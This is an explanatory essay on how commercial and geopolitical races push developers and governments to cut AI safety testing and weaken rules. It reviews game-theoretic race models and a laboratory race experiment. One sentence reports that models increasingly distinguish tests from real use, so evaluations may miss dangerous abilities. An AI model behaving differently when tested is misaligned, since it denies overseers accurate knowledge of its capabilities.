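# How competition between states and between firms can weaken safety oversight of AI in sensitive uses

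## What the argument claims

Race dynamics arise when competitors act faster or less carefully than they would alone because each gains from being ahead. For example, two companies that sell sepsis-detection software to hospitals are in such a race if each skips its last clinical trial because the other is about to sign contracts. Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) worry that this pressure pushes companies, armed forces and governments to put AI into sensitive uses before anyone has checked that it is safe. A use is sensitive if an error can kill or injure people, take away their rights or disable an essential service. Examples include targeting missiles and advising judges on bail.

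Within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). In theory, each could have slowed down at any time. But their proposals depended on the others joining in and, to an extent, on government regulation, according to Huamani and Chan in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and pushback from President Donald Trump as obstacles. Industry insiders told Mills that the race and the push for safety may be impossible to reconcile (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026).

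### The four links

Taken apart, the argument has four links:

1. Being first pays.
2. Safety work costs time.
3. Rivals cannot trust each other to wait.
4. Governments can loosen the rules that would stop the race, and companies can avoid those rules by moving.

The argument depends on four conditions: being first brings an advantage, safety work takes time or money, rivals distrust each other, and rules are not reliably enforced. If either of the first two were missing, nobody would have a reason to cut corners. If rivals trusted each other, they could agree to go slowly. If rules were reliably enforced, a regulator could stop the race even among rivals who completely distrusted each other.

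In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, give the fullest early explanation of why companies would benefit from being first. A leader can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals. They also acknowledge doubts about this premise. A company that comes second can free-ride on the leader's research, learn from how the market responded and wait for regulators to decide what to do, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh the leader's. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast. Supporting this link in the argument would require evidence that leaders keep something followers cannot soon get. Beliefs matter too, because managers and generals who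 wrongly think the prize is enormous will hurry just as much.

One claim is that safety takes time, which is mostly obvious. Developers have to curate data, test the system and sometimes do new research before they can say that it is reliable. Some safety measures also limit what developers can sell, such as capping the speed of a self-driving car or not selling a lucrative kind of facial recognition. Testing has recently become harder too. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

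Unsafe products cost firms money by driving away customers, bringing lawsuits and inviting regulation. In a well-functioning market, that would be reason enough to test properly. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker for AI than for most products, partly because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and partly because of externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the people at risk included pedestrians who had never bought a Volkswagen. The externality is greater for software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, because a court buys it and the defendant bears the consequences of its mistakes.

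It is hard to show that rivalry, rather than some other time pressure, caused safety work to be cut short. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The case is strong evidence that skipping tests can kill, but much weaker evidence about races, because the program manager blamed a funding deadline and no foreign competitor appears in that account.

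Distrust leads competitors to match each other's safety cuts. Suppose one company trims its testing to ship a month earlier. This raises its chance of coming first and lowers everyone else's, so a second company trims too, and then a third. If they all trim by the same amount, they finish in about the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem: everyone would be better off if all held back, but each expects to lose by holding back alone. Researchers use formal race models to work out how far the cuts go. Not every collective action problem is bad for the public. A price war has the same structure and benefits shoppers, but competition to cut testing puts other people's safety at risk.

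Companies have put some of this distrust in writing. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Miles Brundage points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. Distrust between countries is even easier to find. Days after the American executives called for a slowdown, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), attributed the call to a wish to keep their market dominance, an explanation that gives any Chinese developer who believes it no reason to wait. The newspaper noted that the same companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares.

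Evidence that competitors would slow down if they could verify that their rivals had done so would strongly support the link between competition and weaker safety oversight. If a company would cut corners even when certain that its rivals had slowed down, its behavior has a different cause, which an inspection agreement would not address.

The last link concerns the rules. Drug companies also gain by getting to market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they do not race to the bottom on safety, each lowering its standards in response to the others. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. If AI had a similar minimum standard, competition could do little damage even if the other three links held.

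Competition can weaken minimum safety standards in two ways. The first is regulatory competition, in which governments set rules to attract or keep investment, talent or strategic advantage. For example, a country might waive clinical trials for sepsis software in the hope that its makers will open offices there. The second is regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity, company or product under laxer rules to avoid stricter ones. A sepsis software company does this if it launches in that country to skip the trial it would need at home. Askell and colleagues worried that AI companies can relocate so easily that national regulation might produce competition between regulators instead of safer AI.

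Some research shows that regulatory competition sometimes raises standards. Firms also can't avoid a market-access rule by moving, because it covers whatever is sold in a territory, wherever it was made. Strict standards can spread abroad this way, which lawyers call the Brussels effect. A company's relocation is therefore weak evidence that competition has lowered standards. The evidence has to show that a government weakened a rule because of its rivals, or that the hazardous activity itself moved. Much of the world also has few binding rules to weaken so far. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

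People who argue that a race between developers leads to unsafe AI in an operating theater often leave out a step. They have to show that the pressure also reaches the buyer, or that the buyer cannot tell a tested product from an untested one. Much of the writing on AI races concerns the companies that build the most capable models, but a company can rush out a new model without any hospital or police force rushing to rely on it, because the buyer also decides whether it is used.

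### Who is racing, and toward what

The term "AI race" covers competitors with quite different reasons to be careful. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and at least in principle they answer to courts and regulators.

Armed forces have no customers to lose and may get little realistic feedback until there is a war. But they badly want weapons that work and stay under their control, and Scharre thinks they might manage AI safety reasonably well if nobody were competing with them. They are also used to accidents. Scharre counts more than 5,000 US service members who died between 2006 and 2020 in accidents unrelated to war. A military that treats such deaths as part of the job may accept an unreliable system if it thinks an enemy is about to field a better one. Written commitments, such as the AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, have to work against that pressure.

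Governments compete as rule-makers. In this role they don't build AI systems, but they affect the race by how strict they make minimum safety standards. *Against the New Space Race*, a critique of race rhetoric, lists pressure on governments to regulate less among the three main harms it identifies. The same government may be buying weapons while it writes safety rules.

"Arms race" is a separate term, which scholars generally keep for an abnormal build-up of weapons or military spending. Scharre borrows a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent. One estimate put US defense spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget, and Scharre concluded that there was no AI arms race. That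 figure is too old to establish whether there is one in 2026. Michael Horowitz had already raised a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile.

In a race to deploy, rivals hurry to put systems into use before each other. This can happen without a surge in spending, because armies with flat budgets can still skip tests to field systems sooner. Armies in an arms race, meanwhile, could in principle test everything they buy. The safety argument is about the race to deploy, so showing that there is no arms race does not refute it.

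### Where the idea comes from

The argument took its present form in about eighteen months. In February 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which assessed the dangers of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and governance, and the dangers of merely talking as if there were one.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette* (May 2018) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Danzig accepted that the US military had good reasons to seek technological superiority, but argued that superiority is not the same as security. Deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents. New technology also spreads quickly to countries whose safety standards may be lower, and their accidents with a pathogen or an AI system can affect every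 country. Danzig therefore wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their systems.

Paul Scharre put the military version of the argument more sharply in Foreign Affairs (2019). He wrote that the perception of a race could prompt everyone to rush unsafe AI into use, and that this was a greater danger to each country than falling behind. Three months later, Askell and colleagues applied the argument to companies. They argued that companies can keep competing over research while agreeing not to compete over safety. Such cooperation is more likely, they wrote, when trust is high and when a company that keeps to an agreement would lose little if another broke it.

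### Two rival views

People who favor speed do not usually deny that haste causes accidents, but they think losing would be worse. In a 2021 passage quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, the US National Security Commission on AI warned that delay would push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans, who might have to fight a modern enemy with outdated tools. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". On this view, caution is itself dangerous because whoever holds back leaves the future to someone worse.

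In a more careful version of the argument, speed is a means to safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the country "cash in" part of it, using the spare months to make the most powerful systems safe. This has some merit, and Askell and colleagues likewise note that the further ahead a front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed.

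Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the plan assumes China would let itself fall decisively behind without attacking first, and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. A further problem is that a national lead does not give any one company the same lead over its domestic rivals. Even if American AI is months ahead of China's, Anthropic and OpenAI may be only weeks apart, in which case neither would have months to use for safety.

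The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds in the RAND collection. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before very capable AI arrives, when states are guessing at each other's abilities and may guess wrong, so a faster and more open race could be safer. This argument depends heavily on openness, and Kreps concedes that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it.

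The other rival view is that talk of a race creates the race. Leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death contest "will react accordingly", one critic says in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgment that US-associated actors built and promoted almost all of that story, and add that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

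Some of the best evidence that talk of competition with China weakens support for AI regulation comes from Andreessen, who uses such talk himself. According to Responsible Statecraft, he has described policymakers in Washington who start out in favor of regulating AI but switch to wanting American companies to beat the Chinese once China comes up.

Most of the four links still hold under this view, since people who only believe they are in a race may still skip tests. But the remedy changes, because leaders could remove part of the pressure by describing the situation differently. That seems more promising for governments than for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for the same customers and investors even if nobody in Washington mentioned China.

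## How a race changes the safety a competitor chooses

How much safety a competitor gives up in a race depends on how close its rivals are, how much it minds losing to them, and what it knows about them. Researchers model these effects with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. Nearly all of their models assume a safety-speed trade-off, meaning that safety work slows a competitor down or makes its product less capable.

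These models are useful mainly for finding out which conditions make a race dangerous, some of which are hard to guess. The disaster risks they produce are not forecasts, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in the models.

### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on. In it, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the safety levels the losers chose.

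A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival's success. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. The runner-up can still win, but it has to make up the gap by skipping precautions, which means cutting its safety to just below s − D, where s is the leader's safety. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e, which makes staying behind worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up is content to stay behind when

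(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up to overtake. It therefore chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1.

Full safety lowers the leader's score by one unit, so a lead of 0.2 offsets a fifth of that loss. With e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. With e = 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent. With e = 0.2, the leader chooses full safety and the risk is zero.

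In the middle case, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up must cut its own to about 0.2 to win, and an AI that works a fifth of the time is worth 0.2 to it. Staying behind is worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, overtaking would be worth 0.4 to the runner-up and staying behind only 0.3, so the runner-up would overtake and the leader would lose.

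This result gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a country can use a lead to improve safety. But teams in the model cannot change their capability, so it shows only what a leader can do with a lead it already has. It doesn't address whether building that lead is worth the danger along the way.

Lower enmity makes the race safer at any given lead, and companies could reduce enmity by sharing the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a pledge that the winner will give a fixed share of its profits to good causes. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the winner must give away half. Even if the companies value those causes no more than a rival's success, the gap between winning and losing shrinks, effective enmity drops from 0.5 to about 0.33, and the disaster risk falls from 60 to 40 percent. The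 pledge works only if companies believe the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with an enormous windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race often becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable the competitors are. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. In their model, capabilities vary at random between zero and some maximum. When the maximum is high, capability matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

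Their formulas lead to these disaster risks:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind, which is more common than all the teams being weak. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are safest because they cannot tell whether their position makes cutting corners worth the risk.

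In the last row of the table, where enmity is moderate and skill matters little, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception, although they write in their abstract simply that danger increases with how much teams know.

The exception is quite large once luck can affect who wins. In the original model, by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, which is a strange assumption about research. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modeled two states racing for a dangerous military technology, where the weaker state sometimes wins. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead matters. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77 percent of the time. At zero, each state has an even chance, and as decisiveness grows without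 limit, the model approaches the original.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but drastically cut safety to win if they learn that they are close. In the plotted case, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, a state gains so little from cutting safety, even when it knows that its rival is close, that the reduction in competition matters more.

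So whether openness helps depends partly on the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for something that works, and high when a new product builds on an existing one. Two companies upgrading similar hospital software are probably in a decisive race, and learning that they are equally advanced may be dangerous.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give fit the model but do not test it very hard. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States built missiles quickly, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961 it had 40 to the Soviets' 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a case of secrecy making a race riskier, but their evidence is the number of missiles each side built, and they name no safety work that either side skipped.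 They also describe how the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay for more calculations. The Manhattan Project went ahead with its first test while Teller was still worried, but only after the team had shown that the danger was improbable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled races in which the loser's safety affects the risk, which is more useful for understanding sensitive uses. A hospital may buy the second-best sepsis detector because it is cheaper, and its patients then depend on how carefully that detector's maker worked. The researchers found that the race becomes more dangerous when both sides' safety matters, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and leaves more of the work to the other. If enmity is at its maximum, neither side knows its capability, and both contribute equally to the risk,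 each may choose only half as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety counted.

A large lead does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If enmity between the rivals is only moderate, or if the weaker state is not very capable, the weaker state does not deploy the technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize this line of work as finding that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. The high-enmity result conflicts with the formula s = D/e, in which a longer lead never reduces safety.

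### When a safety rule would help

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) argue in *To regulate or not* that forcing racing companies to slow down by regulation would sometimes be useless and sometimes harmful.

In one model of such a race, a team either follows safety procedures or ignores them and works faster. Teams copy whichever behavior brings the largest gains, so they don't need to calculate an equilibrium. In the model, v is how many times faster a careless team works than a careful one, and p is the probability that its carelessness ends in a disaster that wipes out its gains. The simplest version covers short races, in which the final prize is worth far more than anything a team earns along the way.

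Two careful teams share the prize. Two careless teams also share it, and they get there v times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. They would both be better off careful if v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that

p > 1 − 1/v.

Whether teams will actually be careful is a different matter. A careless team takes the whole prize from a careful rival and half of it from another careless one. A careful team gets nothing against a careless rival and half against another careful one. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind, carelessness has 1.5 prizes to gain for every half a prize that care can win. The threefold advantage carries over into the condition for careful behavior to spread:

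p > 1 − 1/(3v).

For teams that gain 50 percent in speed by being careless (v = 1.5), the two risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, a safety rule helps because each team does better by cutting corners, although all of them would be better off if nobody did. Above 0.78, the rule changes nothing because the danger of carelessness is enough to make teams behave safely. Below 0.33, Han and colleagues think a rule could do harm, because the teams gain more from speed than they lose in accidents. In long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, they find conditions in which a government should encourage risk-taking.

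The model measures welfare as the average payoff of the teams in the race. Its results hold when a disaster also hurts the other teams, but it leaves out harm to outsiders such as patients and pedestrians. Suppose each disaster also does outsiders as much harm as the prize is worth. At the same speed gain, the lower threshold then falls from 0.33 to about 0.17, because speed has to make up for twice the loss. The upper threshold stays at 0.78, since the teams ignore harm to outsiders when they choose. For products such as sepsis software or self-driving cars, safety rules would therefore help over a wider range of risks than the original thresholds suggest. They could still do harm where the danger is small, for example by delaying a tool that saves many lives and rarely fails.

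### Racing and restraint over time

If superintelligence is dangerous enough, a state is better off not building it when its rival holds back, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma people often use to describe the AI race, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. A state that builds superintelligence alone gets the prize if the system is safe and a catastrophe if it isn't. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, building alone stops being worthwhile once the risk reaches 10 percent. Above that level, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained but prefers to race if the other races, so the rivals mainly need assurance that the other will hold back.

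Companies and states make this choice more than once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can adjust their speed continuously. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate below the companies' top speed. Once the more advanced company passes the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. Racing means going at top speed, and pacing means staying level with the threshold.

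In one example, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of top speed. If both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by half of 2 − 1, or 0.5. If the rate of disaster, averaged in a suitable way over the race, is below 0.5, racing is worth the danger to both companies and they cannot sustain permanent pacing. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up half of 2, or 1, in profit growth. If the rate of disaster is above 1, slowing down is the better choice even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

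When the disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both companies would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a disaster rate of 0.9, in which a leader slows until its rival catches up, then has to start racing again because the rival never stopped. The leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced all along. This small loss is enough to rule out slowing down first. If the rival had responded by pacing too, the same slowdown would have led to lasting safety.

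These thresholds apply to companies whose capabilities and safety start out level. If capabilities are already far beyond the threshold, a leader may keep racing even when the danger is great, because safety would take too long to catch up and the leader's existing systems would stay dangerous in the meantime.

This model includes only risks to the companies' own profits. A flawed bail-assessment tool might cause many people to be wrongly jailed without losing its maker a single contract, let alone destroying the whole market. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this is a low-risk race, and the companies would keep racing. Their hopeful result about restraint applies better to a catastrophe that would ruin every developer than to most of the harms AI can do in hospitals and courts.

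Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a company's progress stays hidden for six months, until it deploys a model, and safety advances at half the top speed of AI development. If the company secretly races for those six months while its rival keeps pace with safety, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can respond. At intermediate risk, companies will therefore keep pace with safety only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

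Armstrong and colleagues' warning about knowledge applies to teams that choose a level of safety once and cannot react to each other. Such teams can use what they know about their rivals only to judge how tempting it is to cut corners. In a continuing race, a company can also see when its rival stops holding back and respond, and the prospect of that response can keep both from rushing. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help when companies can act on what they learn. A single announcement that two rivals are equally capable could still make the race less safe.

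### How much of the hurry comes from rivals

Even a company with no competitors would want to finish early, because money is worth more now than later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this impatience from the effects of competition. Its model covers the period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. Three companies decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy all three companies' future profits.

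Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. If a common rule sets one pace for the whole industry, a company will accept the delay for a cut of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard (total danger over the period), which just offsets the loss from waiting. A company in a race requires a cut of about 8.3 points. Its own impatience accounts for 0.25 of them. Another 0.5 come from an externality, because the company ignores the two thirds of the possible damage from its haste that would fall on its two rivals. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest, since arriving earlier takes customers and profits from the others.

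In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent. Removing the bigger prize for arriving first would by itself close about 91 percent of the gap. But if the companies already took full account of the danger they cause, removing the contest would close only 39 percent. The contest and the companies' failure to take full account of that danger multiply each other's effects, so neither has a single correct share of the gap. Averaged over the two orders in which they could be removed, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent in a milder scenario with a 25 percent risk.

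The contest's large role follows partly from Gan's assumptions. Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then made the contest strong enough to account for that share. The 75 percent risk comes from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The exercise is best read as an argument that, if companies do race that fast and the danger is that large, impatience and ignored harm could not produce such a fast race by themselves.

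Gan's policy results depend on the same numbers, but their direction is plausible. If one company cuts its research to the level that a common rule would set, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk at the old speed would fall to 63 percent, but the companies would speed up and raise it to 66 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

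The number of competitors also affects safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

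In the model, companies race once there are more than a certain number of them, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a disaster would hit a company whether or not it was in the race, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain how an executive can sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on going faster. But an executive who wanted regulation to keep out newcomers would behave the same way, so the model cannot be used to tell which motive an executive has.

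Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each company more resources, such as chips, always speeds up the race, but that the effect on danger depends on the number of companies. With few competitors, more resources can make the outcome safer, because each company has enough to spend on both speed and safety. The government therefore should not necessarily limit AI companies' access to chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see more value than Gan does in one company slowing down first. If it can convincingly commit to slower and safer work, they argue, its competitors should slow down too. According to Gan, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they may even speed up a little when the prize is small.

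In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams can make a race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners on safety under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with many teams.

### When safety does not cost speed

All of these arguments weaken if a safer product is also a better one. A sepsis detector that keeps raising false alarms is dangerous because nurses learn to ignore it, and hospitals will also stop buying it. Similarly, an army gains little from a missile that misses its target. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most advanced AI, argues that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest a good deal in preventing many kinds of accident.

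In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. Suppose instead that safety also improves performance, which makes up for half of this loss. The leader can then choose twice as much safety with the same lead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the maximum, its safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the disaster risk falls from 80 to 60 percent. If better performance makes up for four fifths of the loss, the same leader chooses full safety. If it more than makes up for the loss, the more careful team wins and competition raises safety standards.

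How much a firm earns back from spending on safety depends on whether buyers notice the improvement. They are likely to notice failures that happen often, happen soon and hurt the buyer. They may never notice that a detector misses sepsis in a small group of patients once a year, especially if doctors would have missed some of those cases anyway. Harm to people other than the buyer is an even weaker signal.

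*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly distinguishes ordinary accidents from catastrophes. It predicts that companies will neglect catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. A company cannot learn from customer complaints about a disaster that has never happened, and others would bear much of the cost if one did.

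Testing a product is also different from making it reliable. Of two equally accurate detectors, one that goes through a clinical trial might reach hospitals a year later than one that doesn't. The trial brings in extra sales only if hospitals ask to see the results, so even a company that cares a lot about quality can be tempted to sell before it knows how good its product is. Competition is more likely to shorten the final checks than to stop engineers from fixing faults they already know about.

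### What the models leave out

For sensitive uses, the biggest gap in these models is that none of them gives the buyer any say over safety. A careful hospital could stop an unsafe product by running its own trial. An army under pressure from its rivals could instead increase the danger by fielding a system before its maker thinks it is ready.

Regulators are also rare in these models. Han and colleagues include a very simple form of enforcement, a chance that a careless team gets caught and loses its gains for that round. Gan compares racing with a common rule but does not explain how to make the companies obey it. None of the models includes regulatory competition, which needs separate models.

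In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team also knows exactly how risky its AI is. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.4 knows that its AI will fail 60 percent of the time. Real developers don't know the risk this precisely. They disagree about it, and some will be too optimistic. Because a race rewards speed, the most optimistic team may well finish first, even if most of its rivals judged the risk correctly and held back.

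Some models also simplify how safety improves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two rivals that may deploy AGI early to forestall each other, assumes that both learn about safety at the same pace, regardless of what they do. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that safety research advances at a fixed rate whatever the companies do. In reality, companies do much of that research themselves, and they can make everyone safer by sharing safety methods with rivals, without giving up a lead in capability. Models that take the pace of safety progress as given leave out this kind of sharing.

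Finally, the competitors in these models respond consistently to incentives. They either find their best choice or copy whoever is doing well, and loyalty and shame don't affect what they do. Real people may act differently. An engineer may refuse to sign off on a profitable product, and a manager may panic and cut a test even though the company was never going to lose the race. Behavioral experiments, in which people choose how much risk to take in a race, are one way to find out how much such reactions matter.

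## What happened to safety when people raced

The race models predict that competitors will cut safety when the prize is large and a rival is close. People have faced that choice in a laboratory game and in several industries, and some gave up far more safety than others.

### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paid pairs of people to race as rival technology companies in an online game. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. Each player then saw the other's choice. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent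 chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know which round would be the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Only winners, including those who tied, risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round faced the maximum, and one who had chosen it in half of the rounds faced half of that.

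A race under these rules lasts nine rounds on average. In a race of that length, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. In the two riskier groups, then, both players would do much better if both stayed safe. But each had an incentive to be unsafe, because one unsafe move against a rival who stayed safe would win the whole prize. Even in the riskiest group, one unsafe move in nine meant only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so a player who made it could expect about 99 units instead of 59.

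From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Their taste for risk, which Fernández Domingos and Han measured beforehand by having them pick one of six gambles, did not predict what they did in the race. These results did not match the researchers' two main predictions, registered before they collected any data, that people would play safe more often at the higher maximum risk and that people who liked risk would be unsafe more often.

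The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and its players were unsafe 64 percent of the time. People seem to have responded to danger a little, but a sixfold increase in the maximum risk lowered unsafe play by only about eight percentage points. That difference was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for players' age, sex, nationality and willingness to take risks.

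In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the researchers looked for patterns they had not committed to testing. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. A player with a 45 percent chance of choosing unsafe development after a safe move would have about a 66 percent chance after an unsafe one. The pattern was much weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

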